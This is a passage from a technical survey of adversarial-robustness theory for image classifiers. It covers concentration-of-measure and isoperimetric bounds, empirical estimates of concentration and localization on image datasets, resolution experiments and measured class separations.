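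The published theorem puts both logarithms under a single root, but its proof requires the sum of two roots, as here.

Using only the concentration function makes the bound weaker. For the earlier sphere in 500 dimensions, with an error rate of 1%, the formula can use k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 1/2, which are valid for distances along the sphere's surface. It then shows that 99% of inputs are within 0.27 of an error. The exact isoperimetric inequality lowers that distance to 0.21.

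In return, the method applies to distributions with very different distance measures. If an input consists of 3,072 independent symbols and distance is the number of symbols that differ, a classifier with a 1% error rate has an error within about 170 symbol changes of 99% of inputs. This holds for any alphabet and any distributions of the individual symbols.

Greater accuracy increases the distance from most inputs to the nearest error only very slowly. Mahloujifar and colleagues show that this distance still shrinks towards zero, relative to the size of the space, unless the error rate falls exponentially with the dimension.

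### Theorems that cover perfect classifiers

If a classifier makes no errors, the error set E is empty and there is nothing to enlarge. One can instead pick a label and enlarge the set of inputs that receive any other label. If the chosen label covers at most half the space, that set covers at least half, so nearly every point must be close to it. This argument uses the prediction-change or corrupted-instance definition of an adversarial example.

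*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) applies it to pictures made by a generator, which, like many image-generating networks, turns a list of q independent random numbers from the standard normal distribution into a picture. The generator has to be smooth. In the simplest version, this means that lists at distance t produce pictures at most Lt apart, where L is the generator's Lipschitz constant.

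The classifier's labels divide the space of lists into regions, and the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality limits how far the members of one region can be from the others. With K equally likely labels, the share of pictures whose label changes under some perturbation of length at most η is at least

K·[Φ(a + η/L) − Φ(a)], where a = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/K).

For η = L, this bound is 68% with two labels, 89% with ten and 98% with 1,000. More labels make a classifier easier to attack because each region is smaller and its members are closer to the edge. With two labels, a flat boundary in the space of lists achieves the bound exactly if the generator stretches all distances equally.

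The formula does not contain q, the number of random inputs, so q matters only for deciding whether a perturbation of length L is small. A list of q random inputs has a typical length of √q. Suppose the generator is scaled so that pictures have the same typical length. If L is 1 and there are 10,000 random inputs, a perturbation of length L is 1% of the length of a typical picture.

The altered picture in this theorem is another output of the generator, so these adversarial examples resemble the data. An attacker who can also use pictures the generator cannot produce may succeed with a smaller change, but a suitable defence limits this advantage. Fawzi and colleagues consider a classifier that first replaces its input with the nearest picture the generator can produce. The smallest change that causes this classifier to make an error is at least half as large as the smallest one that stays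 within the generator's outputs.

They also prove that different classifiers share adversarial perturbations. Take two classifiers that disagree on at most a share δ of pictures, and suppose that each label of the first covers at most 1/2 − δ of the data. For at least

1 − √(π/2)·e^(−(η/L)²/2) − 2δ

of the pictures, one perturbation of length at most η changes both answers. With δ = 1% and η = 3L, that is about 97%. Goodfellow and colleagues explained transfer between networks by the similar weights that they learn. Here it follows from accuracy and geometry alone, even for classifiers that have nothing else in common.

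A theorem about every classifier also applies to people. If natural images come from a smooth generator with many random inputs, small perturbations must change human judgements too. Fawzi and colleagues also infer that if human vision is robust to small changes, no generator of this kind can describe natural images.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, do without a generator and work directly in the unit cube. They describe each class by its probability density and write U for the density's highest value. A class spread evenly over the whole cube has U = 1, and one spread evenly over 1% of the cube has U = 100. Suppose the classifier gives the class's label to at most half the cube. Then a random member of the class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within an ℓ2 distance of ε, with a probability of at least

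1 − U·e^(−πε²)/(2πε).

The published theorem has 2π in the exponent where this formula has π, a misprint that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues identified by following the proof. Changing every number in a CIFAR-10 picture by eight brightness steps gives a change of length ε = 1.74. At that ε, the correct bound is above zero only if U is below about 150,000, while the misprinted bound is above zero for U up to about two billion.

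The proof transfers the Gaussian inequality to the cube. Applying Φ to each of d independent standard Gaussian numbers gives a uniformly random point in the cube. Φ's slope is at most 1/√(2π), so this map shrinks every distance by a factor of at least √(2π), or about 2.5. Enlarging a set with half the cube's volume by ε therefore makes it fill at least Φ(√(2π)·ε) of the cube. Only the remaining points can be safe, and their volume is at most e^(−πε²)/(2πε). If a class's density never exceeds U, the probability that a point from that class is among them is at most U times this bound.

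The same bound holds for ℓ∞ attacks but is weak. At a budget of 8/255, it guarantees nothing even for U = 1. A sharper version accounts for how little of the cube one label covers. If a class is spread evenly over a tenth of the cube and the classifier's region for it has the same volume, at least 13% of its members are vulnerable. If both cover a thousandth of the cube, at least 23% are vulnerable.

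A better proof would not remove this weakness. For example, a classifier can use a single coordinate, giving one label when it is below 1/2 and another when it is above. Enlarging one half of the cube by an ℓ∞ distance of 8/255 adds only a slab of that thickness, so the half grows from 50% of the cube to 53.1%, almost exactly the minimum that the inequality requires. Isoperimetry alone therefore cannot rule out ℓ∞ robustness in the cube at the budgets that researchers usually study.

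For attacks that change k coordinates by any amount, Shafahi and colleagues show that the probability of success is at least 1 − 2U·e^(−k²/d). For U = 1 and d = 3,072, changing 128 coordinates is enough for 99% of the class.

### Forcing a particular label

All of these results allow the attacker to settle for any wrong label. A targeted attack has to produce a chosen one, whose region may be much smaller than half the cube. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extend the cube theorem to this case by assuming that every label covers at least some volume V₀. Enlarging the target region by

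ε₀ = √(ln(1/V₀)/π)

is enough to bring it to half the cube. From there, the earlier argument applies. All but U·e^(−πε²) of a class can therefore reach the target label with a change just over ε + ε₀ in length.

If each label covers at least a thousandth of the cube, ε₀ is 1.48 in any dimension, so it adds proportionally less to a longer attack. On a CIFAR-10 picture, changing every coordinate by eight brightness steps gives an attack of length 1.74, and choosing the label could increase the required length by 85%. On a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the same change per coordinate has length 12.2, and the increase could be 12%. For a fixed average change per pixel, the relative increase approaches zero as the resolution rises.

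The limit depends on V₀ staying fixed as the dimension grows. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues argue that this is reasonable because m labels divide the whole cube into regions with an average volume of 1/m. But one region can still be far smaller than the average. If V₀ shrinks exponentially with the dimension, ε₀ grows as fast as ε and does not become negligible relative to it.

### How the theorems compare

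In the table, μ is the classifier's error rate, and the last column gives the conclusion in the notation used above.

| Result | Assumption about the data | Definition of an adversarial example | Distance | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gilmer and colleagues | Uniform on a sphere | Error region, with μ above zero | ℓ2 | The average distance to an error is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√d |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | Any normal Lévy family | Error region, with μ above zero | The family's own, such as ℓ2 or the number of changed symbols | All but a share γ of inputs have an error within (√ln(k₁/μ) + √ln(k₁/γ))/√(k₂d) |
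| Fawzi and colleagues | A smooth generator with bell-curve inputs | Prediction change | Any norm in which the generator is smooth | If no label has more than half the data, at least 1 − √(π/2)·e^(−(η/L)²/2) of inputs change label within η |
| Shafahi and colleagues | Density at most U in the unit cube | Corrupted instance | ℓ2; weaker for ℓ∞ | At least 1 − U·e^(−πε²)/(2πε) of a class is misclassified or vulnerable within ε |
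| Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues | Density at most U, and every label covers at least V₀ of the cube | Corrupted instance with a chosen label | ℓ2 | At least 1 − U·e^(−πε²) of a class can reach the chosen label within about ε + √(ln(1/V₀)/π) |

### Errors, gaps between classes and spread-out data

The two error-region theorems link a classifier's error rate to the distance from typical inputs to an error. Both can improve together, so the theorems do not show that a robust classifier is impossible. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues describe the spheres result as covering even an optimal classifier, but its proof needs a non-zero error rate. The quadratic network with 500 correct coefficients is a counterexample to their description.

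A gap between the classes does not protect a classifier that makes errors. The two spheres are 0.3 apart, but the theorem uses only the inner one and shows that errors on it are close to its other points. Moving the outer sphere to radius 100 would make the task easier to learn, but any classifier that still got 1% of the inner sphere wrong would have errors just as close as before.

A perfect classifier's robustness depends on the gap between the classes, and the other theorems work because their assumptions keep this gap small. In the cube, the inequality behind the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues implies that two classes that each fill 1% of the volume are at most 1.86 apart in ℓ2 distance, in any number of dimensions. The point halfway between the closest pair of points from the two classes gets only one label, so at least one of the pair has a differently labelled point within 0.93.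 A bounded density therefore limits how far apart the true classes can be, regardless of the classifier. A smooth generator also limits this distance. Fawzi and colleagues also allow a generator that jumps between separate groups of pictures, but then their bound gives no guarantee for perturbations shorter than the jump.

The requirement that U be moderate is much stricter than it looks. Suppose a class is uniform over the unit cube, except that none of its inputs has a coordinate in the top half percent of the range. The class then fills a cube with sides of 0.995, which in 3,072 dimensions has only about one five-millionth of the unit cube's volume. This makes U nearly five million, and the bound at ε = 1.74 is negative.

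If the classifier gives other labels to at least half of the smaller cube, the same argument applies inside that cube, and the class is almost as fragile as before. A large U can therefore mean that the data are well separated, or only that the unit cube was a poor choice of surrounding space. A bound below zero is not evidence that a robust classifier exists.

A higher dimension does not by itself make the limits worse either. The averaging argument about copied pixels showed this for ℓ∞ changes, and Shafahi and colleagues prove it for ℓ2 changes. If each pixel becomes a b by b block of copies, ℓ2 distances between pictures grow by a factor of b, and so does the smallest budget at which every classifier has adversarial examples for a given share of a class. In the formula, U grows just fast enough to cancel the benefit the attacker would otherwise get from the larger budget.

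The theorems also assume that the classifier labels every point. A classifier allowed to answer "don't know" can label only small regions around the data and leave wide unlabeled gaps between them. Shafahi and colleagues point out that an attacker could still make such a classifier useless by pushing images into the gaps.

The concentric spheres do not require such an option. A classifier that measures the length of the input and answers "inner" below 1.15 is always right, and no change shorter than 0.15 alters its answer. A robust classifier therefore exists for this task when changes are limited to less than 0.15.

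A learner also doesn't need to know the rule in advance. Garg, Sharan and colleagues (2018) prove in *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* that a method based on distances between training points finds a nearly perfect robust classifier from a modest amount of data. In high dimensions, two random points on the inner sphere are about 1.41 apart, two on the outer sphere about 1.84, and one from each about 1.64. The method links any two points closer than a threshold slightly above 1.41, so all the inner points form one connected group while the outer points remain isolated. A new point either joins the group or stays isolated, and moving it by up to 0.0375, an eighth of the gap between the spheres, almost never changes the result.

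Under the theorem of Gilmer and colleagues, errors can stay at a fixed distance only if the error rate shrinks exponentially with the dimension. This classifier is consistent with the theorem because the share of points on which it can fail shrinks that fast. A nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training point, uses the same distances more simply but gets the outer sphere wrong, because outer points are closer to inner points than to each other. Garg and colleagues show that the data contain enough information for robustness here, so the fragility of the ReLU networks trained on 50 million points comes from how they learn.

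## Do those bounds hold for real images?

The theorems in the previous section assume that data spread out through a sphere, a cube or the input space of a smooth generator, but photographs may not. One way to check is to look for a set of errors that stays far from most images in a dataset, which would be impossible if the images were strongly concentrated. Another is to estimate how much of the cube a class of images fills.

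### Searching for errors far from most images

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, proposed a way to measure concentration from a sample of images. They define a dataset's intrinsic robustness as the highest robust accuracy that any classifier can reach if it gets at least a share α of the inputs wrong. Without that condition, a perfect classifier would score 100% under the error-region definition they use. If E is the set of inputs a classifier gets wrong, it is vulnerable at every input within ε of E. The intrinsic robustness is therefore

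1 − (the smallest share of inputs that can lie within ε of E),

where E can be any set that contains at least a share α of the inputs.

Any set E gives a lower bound on intrinsic robustness. If E covers 5% of the images and only 6% lie within ε of it, intrinsic robustness is at least 94%, and a better search can only raise this bound.

The search is difficult because nobody knows the probability distribution of natural images and there are far too many sets to try. A complicated set could also avoid every image in the sample and still lie close to most new ones. Mahloujifar and colleagues therefore search only a family of simple sets. They prove that the sample gives nearly the right answer for such a family if the ε-neighbourhoods of its sets are simple too. If the family grows slowly enough as the sample grows, the best value found in it converges to the true concentration.

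For ℓ∞ budgets, Mahloujifar and colleagues use error sets that consist of everything outside a limited number of boxes. Their program ranks the training images by the distance to their k-th nearest neighbour and groups those in the densest areas into clusters. It then draws a box around each cluster and widens it by ε on every side. Everything outside the widened boxes counts as an error, so the clustered images are all at least ε from an error. The program may not find the best such set.

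Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, replaced the boxes with half-spaces, the sets on one side of a flat boundary. For example, suppose a classifier errs on exactly the darkest 5% of pictures. An attack that changes every pixel by at most 8/255 changes a picture's average brightness by at most 8/255, so it succeeds only on pictures that are already almost dark enough to be misclassified. There are few of these because pictures vary a lot in brightness.

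The general method looks for other directions of this kind. For a half-space with weights w, the ℓ∞ distance from a point is the gap between its weighted total and the threshold, divided by ‖w‖₁. A good direction is therefore one along which the images vary a lot and ‖w‖₁ is small. The program tries each principal component of the images (the directions in which they vary most), as well as versions with the weights raised to various powers. For each direction, it sets the threshold so that a share α of the images falls on the error side.

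Prescott and colleagues first tested both methods on 30,000 points from a standard Gaussian distribution in 784 dimensions, where the exact answer is known. If a set contains 5% of the probability and the ℓ∞ budget is 1, the smallest possible neighbourhood contains 25.95% of the probability. The half-space method found one containing 26.4%, and the older method found one containing 89.8%.

They then applied the half-space method to images, with α = 1% for MNIST and 5% for CIFAR-10, roughly the error rates of the best ordinary classifiers. The table gives the resulting lower bounds on intrinsic robustness, measured on images not used in the search.

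| Dataset | ℓ∞ budget | Boxes (2019) | Half-spaces (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 96.4% | 98.7% |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 94.1% | 98.5% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 92.8% | 98.3% |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 90.1% | 98.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 86.3% | 94.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 81.9% | 93.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 71.2% | 92.7% |

The networks that Mądry and colleagues (2017) trained on PGD attacks in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* were among the most robust of the time. Under attack, they correctly classified about 89% of MNIST images at a budget of 0.3 and about 46% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. On MNIST, they were about four points below the limit according to the 2019 estimate, but the half-space estimate widened the gap to nine. On CIFAR-10, the gap is 48 points.

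Concentration can explain very little of that gap. At 8/255, the set that the half-space method found covers 5.2% of CIFAR-10, and its neighbourhood covers 6.3%. An error rate of about 5% therefore forces at most about one more image in a hundred to be vulnerable. Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration is not an important reason why networks are fragile on these datasets.

Their classifier is purely theoretical. It gives the true label everywhere outside the half-space and a wrong label inside it, so building it requires knowing all the true labels, and it may be impossible to learn. The error-region definition also doesn't count a changed prediction as an error when the input has crossed a true class boundary. The estimate therefore doesn't show whether the classes are far enough apart for robustness in the usual sense, a question the next section discusses.

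This test is also easy to pass in the ℓ∞ norm, because even a uniformly filled cube shows little concentration at a budget of 8/255. The ℓ2 norm gives a harder test, because the cube is strongly concentrated in that norm. Mahloujifar and colleagues report that Gilmer and colleagues found a region containing 1% of MNIST at an average ℓ2 distance of 6.59 from the other images. If the images filled the cube evenly, the isoperimetric inequality would limit that average to about 0.93, assuming pixel values between 0 and 1. MNIST is therefore far less concentrated than the cube in this norm too.

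### Which images do networks get wrong?

A classifier that errs only on the darkest pictures would be strange, because darkness alone does not make a picture hard to classify. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, object that concentration ignores labels. Shuffling a dataset's labels would leave its concentration unchanged but could make the dataset impossible to learn.

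They illustrate the problem with two bell-shaped clouds of data, one for each class. The small error set whose neighbourhood grows the least is a half-space at the end of one cloud farthest from the other class. Any sensible method classifies those points correctly and makes its mistakes near the boundary between the clouds. The limit from concentration therefore describes a classifier that no ordinary training method would produce.

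Their remedy uses CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which many people labelled each CIFAR-10 test picture. A picture's label uncertainty is

1 − (share of people who chose the official label) + (largest share who chose any other label).

If 70% of people say "cat", the official label, and 20% say "dog", the uncertainty is 1 − 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.5. The value is 0 if everyone agrees with the official label, 1 if another label is equally popular, and 2 if everyone agrees on a different label. Zhang and Evans found that the errors of leading networks have a much higher average uncertainty than randomly chosen sets of pictures. They then repeated the search for slow-growing sets, allowing only sets with an average uncertainty about as high as that of the networks' errors.

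This considerably lowers the estimated limit on CIFAR-10, both for ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 and for ℓ2 changes of 0.5. Zhang and Evans suggest that ambiguous images explain more of the fragility of robustly trained networks than concentration does. But they chose the minimum uncertainty to match those networks' errors, so their limit depends partly on the networks it is meant to explain. It applies only to classifiers that make similar mistakes, and a classifier that handled ambiguous images better could exceed it.

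### When robust classifiers can exist

These estimates concern particular datasets. In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) asked more generally what properties a data distribution must have for a robust classifier to exist. Their answer involves localization, which means that most of a class's probability lies in a region of exponentially small volume. They call this property "concentration", although it is nearly the opposite of concentration of measure. The name "localization" comes from Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues.

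In their setting, all inputs lie in a ball of radius 1, and a change within the ℓ2 budget ε never takes an input outside the ball. A class is localized at rate ε, with exceptions δ, if some set S contains at least 1 − δ of its probability and

Vol(S) ≤ C·e^(−εd)

for a constant C. Their first theorem makes this a necessary condition for robustness. If a classifier's robust accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then at least one class is localized in this sense, with C equal to the volume of the region where the classifier gives that class's label. If there are K equally common classes, all of them are localized, with exceptions of at most Kδ.

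The proof takes three steps.

1. At least one class has a robust accuracy of 1 − δ or more. Let A be the region where the classifier gives that class's label, and let S be the points of A that are more than ε from any other label. S contains at least 1 − δ of the class.
2. Placing a ball of radius ε around every point of S produces a set that still fits inside A. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality gives the least volume such a set can have. If B is the ball of radius 1, then Vol(S)^(1/d) + ε·Vol(B)^(1/d) ≤ Vol(A)^(1/d).
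3. A lies inside B, so its volume is no larger than that of B. The inequality therefore gives Vol(S) ≤ (1 − ε)^d·Vol(A), which is at most e^(−εd)·Vol(A).

To apply this to CIFAR-10, we can divide all distances by 27.7 so that the unit cube fits inside the ball. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 then becomes 0.018, and the safe points fill at most about one part in 10²⁴ of the region with their label.

This condition is easy to satisfy in high dimensions. The setting already requires every input to be at least ε from the surface of the ball, so all the data lie in a ball of radius 1 − ε, which has at most e^(−εd) of the full ball's volume. If C may be as large as the full ball's volume, every class meets the condition regardless of the classifier. Finding that images occupy an exponentially small volume is therefore weak evidence that a robust classifier exists.

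Localization is also not sufficient, because all the classes could occupy the same small region. Pal and colleagues therefore also require the classes to be separate. Each class k must have a set Sₖ containing at least 1 − δ of its probability, and at most a share τ of the class may lie within 2ε of the other classes' sets. Their second theorem proves that a classifier with a robust accuracy of at least 1 − δ − τ then exists. If the sets are more than 2ε apart, the classifier assigns label k to every point within ε of Sₖ, and no two of these enlarged sets overlap. If some sets are closer together, the classifier excludes the overlapping parts, which lowers its robust accuracy by at most τ. The construction relies on this separation and never uses the small volume of the sets.

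Their example shows why the earlier theorems don't apply to such data. It uses a sphere of radius 1 and a point P on it, with distance measured along the surface. Class 1 occupies the cap within 0.1 of P, and class 2 spreads evenly over the rest of the sphere. Within the cap, the density of class 1 is proportional to 1/sin^(d−2)(r), where r is the distance from P. In high dimensions almost all of a cap's area is near its rim, but this density exactly cancels that effect, so r is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 0.1.

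A flat cut along the edge of the cap separates the two classes perfectly. An attacker with a budget of 0.01 can move a class 1 point across the cut only if r is above 0.09, which is true of 10% of the class. Almost no class 2 points are near the cap, because in high dimensions the cap and its surroundings make up a negligible part of the sphere. If the two classes are equally common, the robust accuracy is therefore about 95% in any high dimension. Shafahi and colleagues' theorem for the sphere does not rule this out, because its bound depends on the highest density of class 1, which is infinite at P.

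The second theorem proves only that a robust classifier exists. It gives no general way to learn that classifier from examples, so it is compatible with results showing that robust classifiers can be computationally hard to find.

### How much of the cube do images fill?

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested photographs for localization at several resolutions. They used three datasets of high-resolution pictures:

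- VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes.
- Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of food in 30 classes.
- ResynthDB has 17,411 computer-generated pictures. The task is to tell which of ten image generators made each one.

For each class, they rotated the coordinate axes to match the principal components of its pictures and measured the smallest box along those axes that contained them all. They then computed

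λ = −ln(volume of the box)/d.

The geometric mean of the box's side lengths is e^(−λ), so the box has the same volume as the unit cube when λ is 0 and gets smaller as λ increases. The table gives the average λ over the classes, with the value for the whole dataset in brackets.

| Dataset | 32 × 32 | 48 × 48 | 64 × 64 | 96 × 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 (0.43) | 1.34 (0.90) | 1.82 (1.35) | 2.91 (2.31) |
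| Food-30 | 0.82 (0.65) | 1.17 (0.96) | 1.53 (1.26) | 2.27 (1.86) |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 (1.17) | 1.66 (1.53) | 2.02 (1.87) | 2.70 (2.46) |

For VegSeed, the typical side falls from 0.45 at 32 pixels to 0.054 at 96. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that the volume of a class shrinks at least exponentially as the dimension grows. Since λ itself rises, the volume may shrink faster than exponentially.

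The exact values depend heavily on how Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues enlarged the datasets. A VegSeed class has only 300 original pictures, which vary in at most 299 directions, while the space of 96 × 96 pixel images has 27,648 dimensions. The box would have no width in the remaining directions, so its volume would be zero and λ would be infinite. To avoid this, they made about 100 altered copies of each VegSeed picture, using flips, rotations, crops, filters and compression. These alterations alone determine the width of the box in more than 27,000 directions, and stronger ones would give a larger box and a lower λ. The researchers describe the alterations as a numerical device, not a faithful sample of the class.

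The rise in λ with resolution may also come partly from a shortage of pictures. At 32 pixels, 30,000 pictures per class are about ten per dimension, but at 96 pixels they are barely one per dimension. With so few pictures, the narrowest directions look narrower than they are. The box also only has to contain the pictures used to build it, so new pictures of the same class could fall outside.

Even a large error in λ would not rescue the cube bound of Shafahi and colleagues. That bound weakens as the highest density U of a class rises, and a class inside a box has a U of at least 1 divided by the volume of the box, or e^(λd). Let MSE be the mean squared error, the average squared change per coordinate, so that ε² = d·MSE. Even at the smallest possible U, the guaranteed share of vulnerable or misclassified pictures is then only

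1 − e^(−d(π·MSE − λ))/(2π√(d·MSE)).

In high dimensions the bound is positive only if the MSE is larger than about λ/π, which is about 0.25 for λ = 0.8. Turning any picture uniformly mid-grey changes each pixel value by at most 0.5, so the MSE is at most 0.25. The bound therefore guarantees nothing at this λ unless the attacker may change a picture more than turning it grey would.

Attacks typically succeed with an MSE of 0.0001 or less. For the bound to guarantee anything at that MSE, λ would have to be below about 0.0003, and the typical side of the box would have to be at least 99.97% as long as the cube's. The smallest value in the table for any class average is more than 2,500 times too large, so the bound guarantees nothing at this MSE, and the choice of alterations hardly affects that conclusion.

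The necessary condition of Pal and colleagues is much easier to meet. Their argument, applied to the unit cube and ignoring its edges, requires a λ of only about 4.1 × √MSE, or 0.04 for an MSE of 0.0001. The measured values are all far above that. But a box around each class doesn't show how far apart the classes are, so the sufficient condition remains untested.

### Are larger pictures easier to attack?

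If the bound guarantees nothing for photographs, we can find out only by experiment whether higher resolution makes them easier to attack. Shafahi and colleagues tested this on MNIST, enlarging the digits from 28 pixels a side to 56 and 112 by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. By their scaling result from the previous section, doubling the side also doubles the ℓ2 budget at which every classifier becomes vulnerable.

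Networks with ordinary training did not match this scaling and became much easier to fool as the pictures grew. Adversarially trained networks matched it, since an attack needed changes twice as long to succeed equally often whenever the side doubled. Their robustness also collapsed abruptly once the changes exceeded a certain length, as the cube theorem predicts. Shafahi and colleagues therefore suspect that these networks were close to the limit for any classifier. The doubling is weak evidence for this, because any network that learns to average the copied pixels would show it, even if it is far from the limit.

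Shafahi and colleagues also compared the 56-pixel digits with CIFAR-10. Both tasks have ten classes and almost the same dimension, 3,136 and 3,072, but the CIFAR-10 networks were much more fragile with either kind of training, so dimension alone cannot explain the difference. They attribute it at least partly to the greater variety of the photographs, which spreads each class over more of the cube and so lowers U.

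Copying pixels enlarges an image without adding the detail found in a real high-resolution photograph. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues instead shrank high-resolution pictures to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side. At each size, they trained four kinds of network in four ways: ordinary training, adversarial training, training on JPEG-compressed pictures, and training on pictures cleaned by a denoising network. Across three datasets, they trained 192 networks.

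Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attacked each network with small gradient steps, stopped as soon as the label was wrong, and recorded the MSE of the change. Their main measure is the MSE enough to fool the network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. As image size rose from 64 to 400 pixels, this MSE for the most robust network at each size fell by a factor of about 15 on VegSeed, 6 on Food-30 and more than 20 on ResynthDB. They conclude that adversarial examples become easier to make as the dimension rises.

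Whether that is true depends on how we measure the change. The total ℓ2 length is √(d·MSE), so it can rise as d grows even while the MSE falls. The table shows both measures for one network design, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on VegSeed. If U were the same at every resolution, the cube bound would guarantee success at a fixed ℓ2 length, so the MSE it requires would fall as 1/d. The fourth column extrapolates that decline from the measurement at 64 pixels.

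| Side in pixels | d | Measured MSE | MSE if it fell as 1/d | Measured ℓ2 length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 12,288 | 0.000242 | 0.000242 | 1.72 |
| 128 | 49,152 | 0.000100 | 0.000061 | 2.22 |
| 256 | 196,608 | 0.000074 | 0.000015 | 3.80 |
| 400 | 480,000 | 0.000043 | 0.000006 | 4.55 |

The ℓ2 length the attack needs rises by a factor of 2.6. The MSE falls by a factor of 5.6, whereas it would fall by a factor of 39 if it scaled as 1/d. But ℓ2 distances between pictures also grow with resolution, and would grow by a factor of 6.25 if the pictures were enlarged by copying pixels. The network therefore becomes more fragile relative to these distances, though much more slowly than the bound with a fixed U would suggest.

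Other networks behave differently. For a ResNet-50 with ordinary training on ResynthDB, the required MSE falls by a factor of about 130 and the ℓ2 length falls from 0.29 to 0.16. For a MobileNet with ordinary training on Food-30, the MSE falls by a factor of 28, but the ℓ2 length rises from 0.39 to 0.46. No single relationship with d fits all these results.

Targeted attacks, which had to produce a particular label, needed larger changes than untargeted ones. On VegSeed they required on average 3.8 times the MSE of an untargeted attack at 64 pixels and 2.3 times at 400. On Food-30 the ratio fell from 3.6 to 2.6, but on ResynthDB it fell from 3.5 to 2.3 and then rose to 3.9. The theorem for targeted attacks predicts a falling ratio because it adds a fixed ℓ2 length for choosing the label. But on Food-30 the added length grew from about 1.7 to 3.2, so the falling ratio there doesn't confirm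 the theorem's explanation.

The number of inputs to the network cannot fully explain the growing fragility. One of the four designs uses CLIP, a ready-made image encoder, and resizes every picture to the 224 by 224 pixels that CLIP takes. With ordinary training on Food-30, the MSE needed to fool this design still fell by a factor of 6.5 as the original picture size rose from 64 to 400 pixels.

The averaging argument for copied pixels also works for photographs, so the growing fragility does not show that larger pictures are inherently harder to classify robustly. A classifier for 256-pixel pictures could average each block of 4 by 4 pixels and pass the result to the network trained at 64 pixels. Averaging cannot increase the MSE of an attack, so fooling this classifier would take at least as much MSE as fooling the 64-pixel network, apart from small differences in how the pictures are shrunk.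 For the adversarially trained ResNet-50 on VegSeed, that is more than three times the MSE the attack needed against the version trained at 256 pixels. However, averaging loses detail, and networks trained on smaller pictures usually classify unaltered pictures less accurately.

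## How far apart are the classes in real datasets, and how much robustness does that allow?

The distance between the classes limits how robust even a perfect classifier can be. Suppose a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog are a distance D apart, and an attacker can move either picture by up to ε. If ε is at least D/2, the attacker can turn either one into the picture halfway between them. The classifier gives that halfway picture only one label, so it must misclassify either the altered cat or the altered dog. If ε is smaller than D/2, the attacker cannot turn both into the same picture, and a classifier can label both correctly under any such attack. This holds in both the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms.

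The class separation is the smallest distance between any two inputs with different true labels. A classifier can therefore have zero robust error only when the perturbation budget is below half that distance. At larger budgets, every classifier has some robust error, though perhaps only on a single pair of inputs.

### Measured separations

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the class separation of four image datasets in the ℓ∞ norm. The datasets were MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (nine classes drawn from ImageNet). For each training image and each test image, they searched for the closest training image with a different label. The last column of the table is half the training separation divided by the usual budget.

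| Dataset | Usual ℓ∞ budget | Smallest distance between training images | Smallest distance from test to training images | Half the training separation, as a multiple of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 18 |

Any two CIFAR-10 training images with different labels differ by at least 54 brightness steps in some coordinate. An attacker would need a budget of at least 27 steps to make two such images identical, and the usual budget is eight. Some researchers use larger budgets on MNIST, which leave less room. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.3 is below half the separation between MNIST classes, but 0.4 is above it.

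The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a few images. Yang and colleagues removed three of SVHN's 73,257 images, two of them copies of one picture labelled "1" and "5", and the third clearly mislabelled. In Restricted ImageNet, three pictures appear twice, once as a cat and once as a dog, and two other training images are very noisy. With the duplicates included, both datasets would have a separation of zero. Removing them is reasonable, since a labelling mistake is not evidence that the classes touch. But the minimum separation is a poor guide to the rest of the data, because the two copies in SVHN would reduce it to zero while forcing only one error in 73,257 images.

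The ℓ∞ norm also makes large separations easy to reach. It measures only the largest difference in any coordinate, and two unrelated photographs will almost always differ a lot in at least one of their 3,072 coordinates. A dataset without near-duplicates would have some separation even with shuffled labels, so separation alone cannot show that a task is learnable. Yang and colleagues found smaller separations with random labels than with the real ones, so images of the same class tend to be closer together than images of different classes.

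### A robust classifier made from distances

If the classes are separated, a classifier that measures the distance from the input to every class and picks the closest is robust. Yang and colleagues prove that it withstands perturbations of size up to r, where r is half the separation. Dividing each distance by r gives scores with a Lipschitz constant L of 1/r. The correct class's score is lower than every other by a gap g of at least 2, so the safe radius g/(2L) is at least r.

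At the usual perturbation budget for CIFAR-10, an attacked training image is within 0.031 of a training image in its own class and at least 0.181 from every training image in any other class.

The proof assumes that the classifier has access to every possible member of each class. In practice, it has only the training images, and the one closest to a new cat image may show a dog. On a finite sample, the proof's construction becomes an ordinary nearest-neighbour rule, which may be neither accurate nor robust on new inputs.

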